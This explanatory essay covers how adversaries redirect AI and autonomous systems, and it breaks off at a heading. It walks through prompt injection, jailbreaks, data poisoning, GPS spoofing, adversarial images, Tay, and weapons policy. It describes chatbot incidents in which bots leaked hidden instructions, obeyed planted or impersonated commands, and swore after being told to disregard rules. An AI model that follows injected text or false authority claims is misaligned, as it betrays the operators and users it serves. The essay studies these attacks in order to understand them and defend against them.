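# Can an enemy talk an AI system into turning on the people who run it?

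## What it means to turn an AI against its operators

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Businesses use language models to answer customers, summarise documents and write software, and increasingly to run other programs on someone's behalf. People direct these systems in ordinary language, which is a large part of their appeal, but this means that anyone who can give one text might be able to direct it, including people who wish its owner harm. Since 2022, security researchers have studied the best-known version of this problem under the name prompt injection. The broader worry is that an enemy could use words to turn any machine against its operators, including robots and weapons as well as chatbots.

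The operator of an AI system is the person or organisation that deploys it and has the right to direct it, together with any users they authorise. An adversary is anyone without that right who tries to make the system act against its operator. The adversary's chance of success depends largely on the system's suggestibility, the degree to which what it reads or is told can change what it does. Language models are highly suggestible by design, unlike pocket calculators, which are hardly suggestible at all.

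### Why instructions and data share a channel

Before a language model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model builds an answer by repeatedly calculating which token is likely to come next and adding one. All the text and images it is processing at each step are its context.

A model at this stage continues whatever text it is given, so it might follow a question with an answer or with five more questions. Developers therefore train it further on conversations in which the assistant does what people ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records where it came from, such as the developer of the application, the user or a tool.

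An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call on to do things like search the web or send an email. The agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model processes the whole conversation again to produce the next step. Anything the tool fetched, such as a web page or a stranger's email, is now part of the model's context.

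*SoK* (2026), a study that maps the ways of building prompt injections, writes the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt, s, holds the application's standing instructions, u is the user's message, and d is data such as documents, web pages and tool output. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as material to work on. But it receives all three as one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the parts. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a different design, notes that a standard model gives a token the same embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it, whether the token appears in an instruction or in data. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

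The markers do carry information, and training can teach a model to give them weight. To measure how much, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the models' internal activity alone, which marker surrounded the text. When they ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening, how the text sounded outweighed its label. Passages that the model had written as its own reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers labelled the entire conversation as the user's words.

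That conversation involved a single model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same measurement also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attackers succeeded 2% of the time when measured role confusion was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) recalls that in the 1960s, callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because the network sent its control signals along the same path as voices. A plastic whistle from a cereal box could make the tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness lasted until a redesign moved the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Schneier sees no such fix for today's language models, because people want what a model reads to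 affect what it does. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue formally that a model which processes trusted and untrusted text together cannot guarantee perfect prevention. Their proof does not cover a separate check outside the model that independently controls what the agent may do.

### The argument from suggestibility

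Put as an argument, the worry takes three lines:

1. An AI system changes its behaviour when someone tells it to.
2. An adversary can tell it things.
3. Therefore an adversary can change its behaviour.

The conclusion follows only if "someone" in the first line means anyone. A bank clerk will move money when the manager says to but not when a stranger does, and is no less useful for that. An AI system might likewise accept direction from some sources and not others.

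The leading developers are trying to build this. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, then developers, then users. Tool outputs and quoted text are at the bottom, at a level called "No Authority", and the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher source has delegated authority to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the intended character and conduct of its Claude models, distinguishes "principals", whose instructions count, from everything else. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but not simply carry them out.

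So the first line of the argument is false of the systems these documents describe, but it may be true of the systems on sale. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation a model will meet. Researchers have also tried to enforce the separation of sources by other means, with mixed results.

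Ranking sources gets even harder when users ask an agent to follow instructions in what it reads. OpenAI describes a user who tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, where an intruder has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The user's request gives the wiki some authority. OpenAI still wants the assistant to notice that this is an odd security update and to ask before doing anything. The assistant therefore has to judge the content of the text as well as its source.

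The argument therefore still holds, but as a claim about how often a given system follows the wrong source and how hard the adversary has to try.

### Three ways to redirect a system

The obvious method is for the adversary to write a new instruction and hope the model treats it as coming from someone with the right to give it. Most research on prompt injection is about this method, and most detectors look for signs of it, such as commands to disregard what came before.

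An adversary can also give the system false beliefs without changing its instructions. ("Belief" can simply mean a statement that the system's actions rely on.) *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval doesn't override any of the agent's instructions, and the agent should probably act on it if it is true. But if it is false, an agent that acts on it pays out money because of a stranger's false claim.

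To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. Only one version of each pair claimed an authority that the user had never granted. Two detectors made by Meta, working from the email alone, could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the user had asked only for read-only work such as a summary, the language model Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. The false claim raised the reply rate by only about four points, which was a smaller failure than replying about half the time without the user's authorisation.

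An agent that disbelieved everything it read would also ignore genuine approvals, and an assistant that cannot act on its user's correspondence is of little use. From this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument assumes that the agent has no way to check the claim. If the finance department keeps a record of approvals, the agent could check the refund against it, so the argument is strongest in the many everyday cases where no record exists. Attackers appear to be moving toward this kind of deception. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means winning someone's trust under a pretext.

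The remaining route is to alter the model itself. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Someone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could also retrain it. In both cases the adversary acts before the conversation starts, so an operator could read every message the system received and find nothing wrong. The change also persists in later conversations.

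Ordinary hacking needs no persuasion, because a thief can get in with a stolen password or a program that exploits a flaw in the code. The form of it most like prompt injection is SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the visitor's text as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, and prefers to compare the language model to a deputy with special privileges whom an outsider can trick into using them. Software engineers can fix an ordinary program with this weakness, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable".

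*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reaches a similar view by comparing agents with operating systems, which have firm policies on whether a program may execute new instructions it comes across, while agents have none yet. Persuasion is therefore easy for an adversary to try, since it requires no flaw in the code and often no technical skill, but it is less reliable than using a stolen password.

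### The user who misuses and the outsider who hijacks

Popular accounts often fail to distinguish attacks by the user from attacks on the user. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a dangerous drug. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the people who deployed the system. The two can overlap, but a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount has used direct prompt injection without a jailbreak, because model makers don't train their models to refuse discounts. In both cases the attacker is the user, who had permission to use the system and went beyond it.

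In indirect prompt injection, the adversary places instructions in material that the system reads while working for someone else. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate does this without touching the recruiter's software, which the recruiter is using as usual. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* traces this kind of attack to a change in AI products: early systems held a conversation between one user and one AI, while a conversation today may include content from many sources, any of which a third party might have written.

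*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to resist such attacks, makes the difference exact by treating the user's request and the adversary's as separate tasks. The user gives the agent a task, *t_u*, and the adversary plants text asking for a different one, *t_adv*. Each task has a test, Φ, which examines the completed run and returns 1 if the agent did the task and 0 if it did not. The two tests allow four possible outcomes, and the attack succeeds in the two where Φ(*t_adv*) = 1, whether or not the agent also did the user's task.

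| | Φ(*t_adv*) = 0 | Φ(*t_adv*) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(*t_u*) = 1 | The agent ignored the attack and finished its work | The agent did both tasks, and the user may notice nothing |
| Φ(*t_u*) = 0 | The attack failed, but so did the work | The agent worked only for the adversary |

In a jailbreak the only task is the user's, and it is harmful, so refusing is a complete defence. Under indirect injection the user's request is reasonable, so refusing leaves it undone and puts the agent in the bottom left of the table. An adversary who only wanted to disrupt the work might be satisfied with that. To reach the top left, the agent must ignore the planted text while still using the legitimate material around it.

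He and colleagues also specify that their adversary cannot change the system prompt, the user's task, the model's weights or the software that runs the agent. The adversary can only plant text in what the agent reads. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little without the number of attempts allowed, because an attacker who fails once can usually try again.

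### Four conditions for harm

An agent can follow an adversary's instruction without anything bad happening. Suppose that a small law firm gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming email, looks things up in client files and sends replies. A rival in a lawsuit wants a confidential draft contract and sends the firm an email designed to get it. For the rival to succeed, four things have to be true:

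1. The adversary's input reaches the system. The assistant reads all incoming mail, so the rival needs only the firm's address. If it read nothing but messages between colleagues, the rival would first have to get into a colleague's account.
2. The system accepts it. The assistant might treat the rival's email as an instruction, or it might believe a false statement in it, say that the client has changed lawyers and the new ones need the draft. It might also do neither, and mention to its user that someone has sent a strange request.
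3. The system has the power to do damage. This assistant can open client files and send mail, which is all the rival requires. Without access to the files, it would have nothing to leak.
4. Nothing stops the action. The firm's mail software could hold back attachments to unknown addresses, or a member of staff could have to approve each message before it leaves. If the staff approve everything without looking, the condition is met after all.

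The firm can protect itself by breaking any one of the four, but it has least control over the second because it did not train the model. Published advice tends to address the others. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: handling untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. The law firm's assistant has all three. Lecture slides from UT Austin, which credit the framing to OpenAI, describe the risk as a combination of an untrusted source of text and a "dangerous sink", meaning a place such as a file system or a network where the agent's actions can change or disclose something.

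The same conditions apply when interpreting laboratory results. In a typical test of indirect injection, the researchers put the hostile text where the agent will find it and give the agent the tools the attack needs, so the first and third conditions are already met. The attack success rate therefore mostly measures the second, whether the agent follows the hostile text. It overstates the danger to an operator whose system lacks those tools or has a working check on their use.

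It can also understate the danger, because an AI system can do damage by giving advice. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that recommend products. Their adversary was a seller who controlled only the text attached to its own product. The seller had no access to the user's private information, gained no new permissions, and could not alter the public facts about the products. Its text directed the assistant to favour the product, connect it with whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. Compared with neutral text, this raised the share of cases in which the user chose the product by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in two others. The "users" were themselves language models, so the figures don't measure how often a person would have gone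 along. But the experiment included a safeguard of the fourth kind, a user with the final decision, and the assistant's own recommendation swayed that decision.

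## 2011 to 2021: drones led astray, a chatbot corrupted by its users, and early warnings about weapons

Until about 2022, few machines could act on ordinary language beyond a fixed list of commands. Someone who wanted to turn a machine against its operator generally had to break into its software or mislead its sensors. A machine with misled sensors still follows its operator's instructions, but with false information about where it is or what is in front of it. Most of the famous cases from this decade involved misled sensors. The main exception is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose users got it to post abuse.

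### The drone that Iran captured

In December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA operated from Afghanistan. The drone had only minor damage. An Iranian engineer later told the *Christian Science Monitor* anonymously that Iran had tricked it into landing. According to the engineer's account, as summarised by Silicon UK, specialists jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then sent it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were arriving at its home base.

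A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Neither government was a neutral witness, so the technical objections count for more. In the Iran Times, John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a think tank, doubted that Iran could detect such a stealthy aircraft. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) also called the claim "highly questionable" in *Drone Hack*, because the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to forge. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged civilian ones, if the drone was designed to fall back on civilian signals when it lost the military ones.

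It is not publicly known whether the drone had such a fallback. GPS specialists cited by Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, thought the technique was possible but were not confident about it. The claim remains unproven, but it raised a question that researchers could test on their own drone.

### How false navigation signals work

A GPS receiver works out its position from timing. Each satellite broadcasts a signal that carries the time it was sent and the satellite's position. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

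ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's own clock. The receiver has four unknowns, three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a tiny change in timing can move the calculated position a long way.

Nothing in an ordinary civilian navigation signal proves that it came from a satellite. In Alabama Public Radio's *Hacking Drones And The Dangers It Presents* (2012), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin described spoofing as generating counterfeit signals that a receiver cannot tell from the real ones. A crude forgery may reveal the attack by making the calculated position jump. The Texas team's equipment instead began with close copies of the genuine signals, made them slightly stronger so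 that the receiver followed them, and then gradually changed their timing.

The team tried this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the team's own Hornet Mini, a small unmanned helicopter of a type that police forces used, configured as the manufacturer sold it. The ground controller told it to hover about 60 feet up. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team sent signals indicating that it was rising, and the autopilot compensated by descending. A safety pilot stood by to stop the helicopter going out of control.

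The attackers never changed the helicopter's instructions. It was still set to hover where its operator had told it to, but it descended because its estimate of its own motion was wrong. This is the same kind of attack as the email with the false refund approval, except that the false information arrives as a radio signal.

Shepard and colleagues reported that they could push the aircraft in any direction for a short time, but that steering it properly would require knowing its true position to within metres at every moment and predicting how its autopilot would react. Making it crash was much easier. The tests therefore support one part of the Iranian story, that false signals can mislead a drone in flight, but they don't show that anyone could bring down a military drone intact.

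Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a comparable device from scratch with a year's work. They saw no quick and cheap fix, but thought a good one would be to add a cryptographic signature to the civilian signals so that receivers could check their origin. This would make forgery much harder, but would not be foolproof.

### Images that make a classifier err

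A signature can protect a radio signal, but there is no comparable way to check the light that reaches a camera. Around 2013, researchers began to find that changes too small for a person to notice could cause errors in image classifiers, which are programs that assign pictures to categories. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their classifier labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern that looked like static, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures looked the same to a person.

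They explained this with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that part of a classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change each number by at most a small amount ε, and chooses to raise it where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the total the same way. If the image contains n numbers and the weights have an average size of m, the total moves by

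ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the total can change a lot even when ε is too small to see. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

Ilyas and colleagues argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the correct label, and that classifiers learn to rely on them. An attacker can alter those patterns without changing anything a person would notice. On this view, the patterns that help make a classifier accurate can also make it easy to mislead.

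Altering a real object to fool a classifier is harder than altering a digital image, because the attacker can't control the camera's distance, angle or lighting. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier identified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. They had trained the classifier themselves, so the result did not show that the stickers would affect a car on the market.

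Tencent Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, took that further step in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The team had already broken into a Tesla Model S and studied how its software processed camera images. It first made the car miss a real lane marking, but this took alterations that a driver would easily notice. Adding a false marking was easier. Three small stickers on the road at a junction made the lane-keeping system detect a lane that did not exist and steer the car towards the side for oncoming traffic.

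Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver could override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. That is a fair point if the driver is attentive, but Tesla was conceding that the software would not have caught the error itself. The stickers contained no message, but researchers later used written signs to redirect robots whose models could read them.

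### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter and other messaging services on 23 March 2016. Tay talked like an American teenager, and Microsoft advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours it was posting racist insults and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after the launch, after it had posted more than 90,000 messages.

On 25 March, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised in a blog post called *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users, who had exploited a vulnerability, and wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft had some reason for its earlier confidence, because its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users and had caused no comparable scandal. Tay briefly came back online on 30 March, by accident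 according to Microsoft, and misbehaved again before going offline.

Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. People often say that the internet taught Tay to be racist in a day, and this may be partly true. But many of the worst posts came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Other offensive posts were replies to fairly ordinary questions, and these are harder to explain. Tay might have reused phrases from earlier conversations, or its underlying model might have changed as it processed them. Some of the material might also have been in the data that Microsoft collected before the launch.

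The attack was more serious if Tay learned from its users than if it only repeated what a user had just typed. Repetition embarrassed Microsoft but did not alter the system. If Tay learned from its users, the attack was data poisoning, and hostile users changed how Tay behaved towards everyone who talked to it afterwards. It is unclear from the public record how much of each happened.

Either way, the attackers needed no technical skill and only the access Microsoft gave everyone. Tay could do little harm because it could only post messages.

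### Scharre's warning about identical machines

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered what would happen if an enemy subverted weapons that choose their own targets. Few such weapons existed then, so he argued mainly from accidents and from other kinds of machines.

Armies buy equipment in large numbers and install the same software on all of it, so a flaw in one unit is almost certainly present in the others. An enemy who finds a way to make one weapon attack the wrong target may therefore be able to do the same to every weapon of that type. People also make terrible mistakes, but they differ from one another, and Scharre thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same one. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces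 will probably suspect a trick, which the machines Scharre had in mind could not do.

In 2015, two security researchers found that they could take control of a Jeep's steering, brakes and transmission over the internet while someone was driving it. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles because the flaw was not limited to that Jeep.

The damage a shared flaw could do depends on how long each weapon can act before someone stops it. Scharre compared several weapons that home in on enemy radars, supposing they all had a fault that made them mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked out, so it has little opportunity to find something else. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours but can hit only one wrong target. A hypothetical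 autonomous drone carrying several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all.

Scharre did not claim that such a disaster was likely. An autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a person and still be more dangerous, because its rare mistakes could happen everywhere at once. Designers could not easily rule this out by testing. Scharre cited the discovery that image classifiers could label pictures that looked like static or wavy lines as animals with more than 99.6% confidence, an error that no person would make and that testers might not think to look for.

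### Human control and other replies

Scharre's answer was to keep a person in the process who could notice that a weapon was misbehaving and stop it before it fired again. The evidence that this works is mixed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile. The operator had to approve the shot and did so, and the crew died. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

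The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Nine days after the first incident, a crew responding to a false missile track brought their battery back to readiness. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired, and the missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Scharre thinks the people involved failed to prevent either incident but stopped many more from following. That seems right, but this safeguard is limited because it works only after people have died.

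If supervisors are far away and can reach a weapon only through software, someone who hacks that software might redirect the weapon and lock them out at the same time. In 2016, most supervised automatic weapons were on crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where someone could physically switch them off. Scharre thought it would be strange to cut a weapon's radio link to keep hackers out, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and the operators would lose their means of regaining control.

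Another reply is to make the machines less alike. If an army's units ran different software or used different sensors, an attack on one might fail against the rest, much as soldiers' differences protect them. This would probably help, but machines with different designs can still fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Similarly, an adversarial example, a picture made to mislead one classifier, often misleads another with a different design or different training data. Different units would also cost more to build, test and repair.

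One could also object that Scharre overstates how independent soldiers are. They follow the same orders and use the same maps, so a convincing fake message from headquarters could mislead a whole division. But each soldier has some chance of noticing that something is wrong, and one who does can warn the others.

Because the machines are identical, engineers who find a flaw can also correct it in every unit, which is hard to do with a bad habit among soldiers. But this helps only if they find the flaw before the enemy uses it, or send out the correction quickly enough afterwards.

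### What the Pentagon required

The US military had rules on this before Scharre's paper. In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes as the first policy on fully autonomous weapons announced by any country. The directive is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it also directly addressed enemies trying to take over a weapon.

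The directive required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Designers had to protect them against tampering and hacking, with stronger protection where more harm could follow. Testers had to check that the weapons worked against "adaptive adversaries". The definition of a failure covered spoofing, decoys, cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact with its operators, for example through jamming, it was not allowed to select and attack new targets by itself.

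These rules would not have protected the RQ-170, because the directive did not apply to unarmed drones. The rules also gave little guidance on how to meet them. A designer could comply with the rule on lost communications by writing a suitable program, but whether a system was judged "sufficiently robust" depended on what the testers thought to try.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change", but the passages on interference did change. The old text referred to losing control of the system to unauthorized parties. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is broader because it also covers someone who makes a weapon misread its surroundings without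 gaining reliable control of it, as the Texas team did with its helicopter.

The revision also took account of machine learning. Weapons that use AI must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The armed services must keep monitoring weapons after deployment, in case changes in their design or surroundings make more testing necessary. Before deploying an autonomous weapon that requires senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

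On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again. Its aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The office said the memorandum also called for adapting commercial and open-source AI to military use. In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the new version shortened testing. The 2023 directive sets no figure for how much interference a weapon must withstand, so the protection it offers against a hostile takeover depends heavily on testing.

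## 2022 to 2024: chatbots talked out of their instructions

GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could carry out tasks described in plain English, and by 2022 companies were paying to build products on it. To offer translation, a developer only had to write a sentence asking for a translation, add whatever the customer typed, and send both to GPT-3 as a single piece of text.

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed on Twitter that text GPT-3 was asked to translate could override the request to translate it. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the request that the passage might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must not follow them.

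Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote up the demonstrations the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and named the attack "prompt injection". Others had already noticed the problem. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety startup, commented on a blog post by Schneier (2022) that he had discovered it on 3 May and disclosed it privately the same day.

Willison also found that a similar attack could make GPT-3 print the developer's instructions. This was a problem for any startup whose product consisted mainly of those instructions.

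### The bot that promoted remote work

Within days, strangers did this in public to a Twitter bot run by Remoteli.io, a website that lists remote jobs. The bot used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. On 15 September, people discovered they could put new instructions in the tweets. They got the bot to accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer and, according to Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*, to take the blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

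When someone asked the bot for its original instructions, it replied that they were to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work in the 'we' form". When a stranger told it to threaten the president, GPT-3 combined that instruction with the company's and wrote that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

Hundreds of people joined in before the bot shut down, as Ars Technica reported in *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022).

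### Why the comparison with SQL injection only goes so far

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on website databases. Suppose a site looks up customers with the command "find the customer whose name is '…'" and fills the gap with whatever the visitor types. A visitor can type a name, a quotation mark and then a command of their own. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest, which might delete the customer list. A parameterised query prevents this by supplying the name separately from the command.

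The comparison is useful because developers make the same mistake in both cases, joining text they trust to text they don't and passing on the result. It also suggested a remedy to Willison, who hoped to send GPT-3 the instructions and the customer's text as separate parameters. But one version of GPT-3 already accepted them separately, and text in the customer's part could still redirect it.

The remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection because SQL has a formal grammar and English, as a language model handles it, does not. SQL's rules determine whether a quotation mark ends a name, so a programmer can remove the flaw by correcting the syntax. A programmer called Glyph pointed out that prompt injection involves no such error. The hostile sentence is well formed, and the model is designed to respond to sentences.

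Four days after naming the attack, Willison published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022). He argued that stopping 99% of SQL injections would not be good enough, because someone would eventually find an attack that got through. With language models, anyone who could write a sentence could look for such an attack. Developers would also have to retest their defences whenever they switched to a new version of the model.

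Some people suggested using a second AI to detect the attacks. Marco Buono defeated such a detector by adding a line to the hostile text that asked the detector to report nothing wrong. In April 2023, Willison added a note to his original post saying that separate parameters now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing kinds of language model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later criticised the comparison with SQL injection on similar grounds.

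### Bing Chat and Sydney

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, used a prompt injection to make it print its hidden instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The instructions included the chatbot's code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. Other rules covered its style, copyrighted song lyrics and jokes that could hurt a group of people.

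Another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list a day later by posing as a developer at OpenAI. This made it less likely that the chatbot had invented the list, as language models sometimes do, and Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that it was genuine. By then Liu's original method had stopped working. Liu guessed that Microsoft had only adjusted a filter, tried a different approach and got the instructions again.

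The leak did Microsoft little harm because the published rules were mostly about manners. It would have been more serious for a company that had put a password in its chatbot's instructions.

The name Sydney soon became associated with a second personality that Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, described seeing in the chatbot. He said their conversation disturbed him so much that he couldn't sleep, GeekWire reported. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post from that week, Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the tone of the person talking to it.

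Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023) reports that Microsoft's immediate remedy was to limit users to 5 questions per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained that a long enough conversation could pull the model away from the tone its designers wanted, even if the user didn't intend it.

### The Chevrolet for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of a dealership, Chevrolet of Watsonville, when a chat window appeared with the words "powered by ChatGPT". White asked the chatbot for a program to solve some fluid dynamics equations, and it wrote one. After White's screenshots spread online, other people tried to get it to do other things.

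Chris Bakke told the chatbot to end every answer by calling it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. It then accepted his offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which had a list price of at least $58,195, according to VentureBeat.

Colin Fraser got a much smaller discount by pretending to be a manager at the dealership and telling the bot what deal to offer. The Decoder reported that the bot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added extras including a weekend at a luxury resort. Fraser lied to the bot about who he was, whereas Bakke had given it a new instruction. Fraser's method might be more worrying, because a dealership could plausibly agree to $17,300 and someone skimming the records might not notice anything odd.

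The Autopian said at the time that it could not prove the screenshots were real. But Fullpath (2023), which supplied the bot, acknowledged that people had got it to price a car at a dollar. The offer was not legally binding, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), and Fullpath quickly switched off the bot on that dealer's site.

Fullpath counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and said that 99% of them had failed, which it presented as a success. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused. A 99% refusal rate isn't bad, but it means that about 30 attempts succeeded in a weekend, and one of those made the news on both sides of the Atlantic. Willison had foreseen this problem with defences that work 99% of the time.

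Reporters who tried to repeat the trick on other dealers' chatbots failed. One bot refused to sell The Autopian's reporter a Chevrolet Blazer for a dollar, and Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a similar failure. The attack may have been harder than the screenshots suggested, or Fullpath's repairs may already have been working.

### The delivery firm's bot

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to trace a parcel through the delivery company DPD's chatbot. It could not help him or put him in touch with a person, so he asked it for a joke, and then for a poem about a useless chatbot. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, he also asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. It called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". Futurism reported that the chatbot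 at first declined to swear, but swore after two requests.

One of Beauchamp's posts received 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD disabled the AI part of its chat and blamed an error in a system update the day before. The chatbot seemed to be back by the following Monday, according to *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

DPD's explanation may well be true. It said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years, and a bad update could have removed a filter or some of the bot's instructions. But the bot evidently still had some rule against swearing, from either DPD or the model's training, because it cited the rule before breaking it. Beauchamp got it to swear by asking again and telling it to disregard any rules, without impersonating anyone.

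### Why the users' words won

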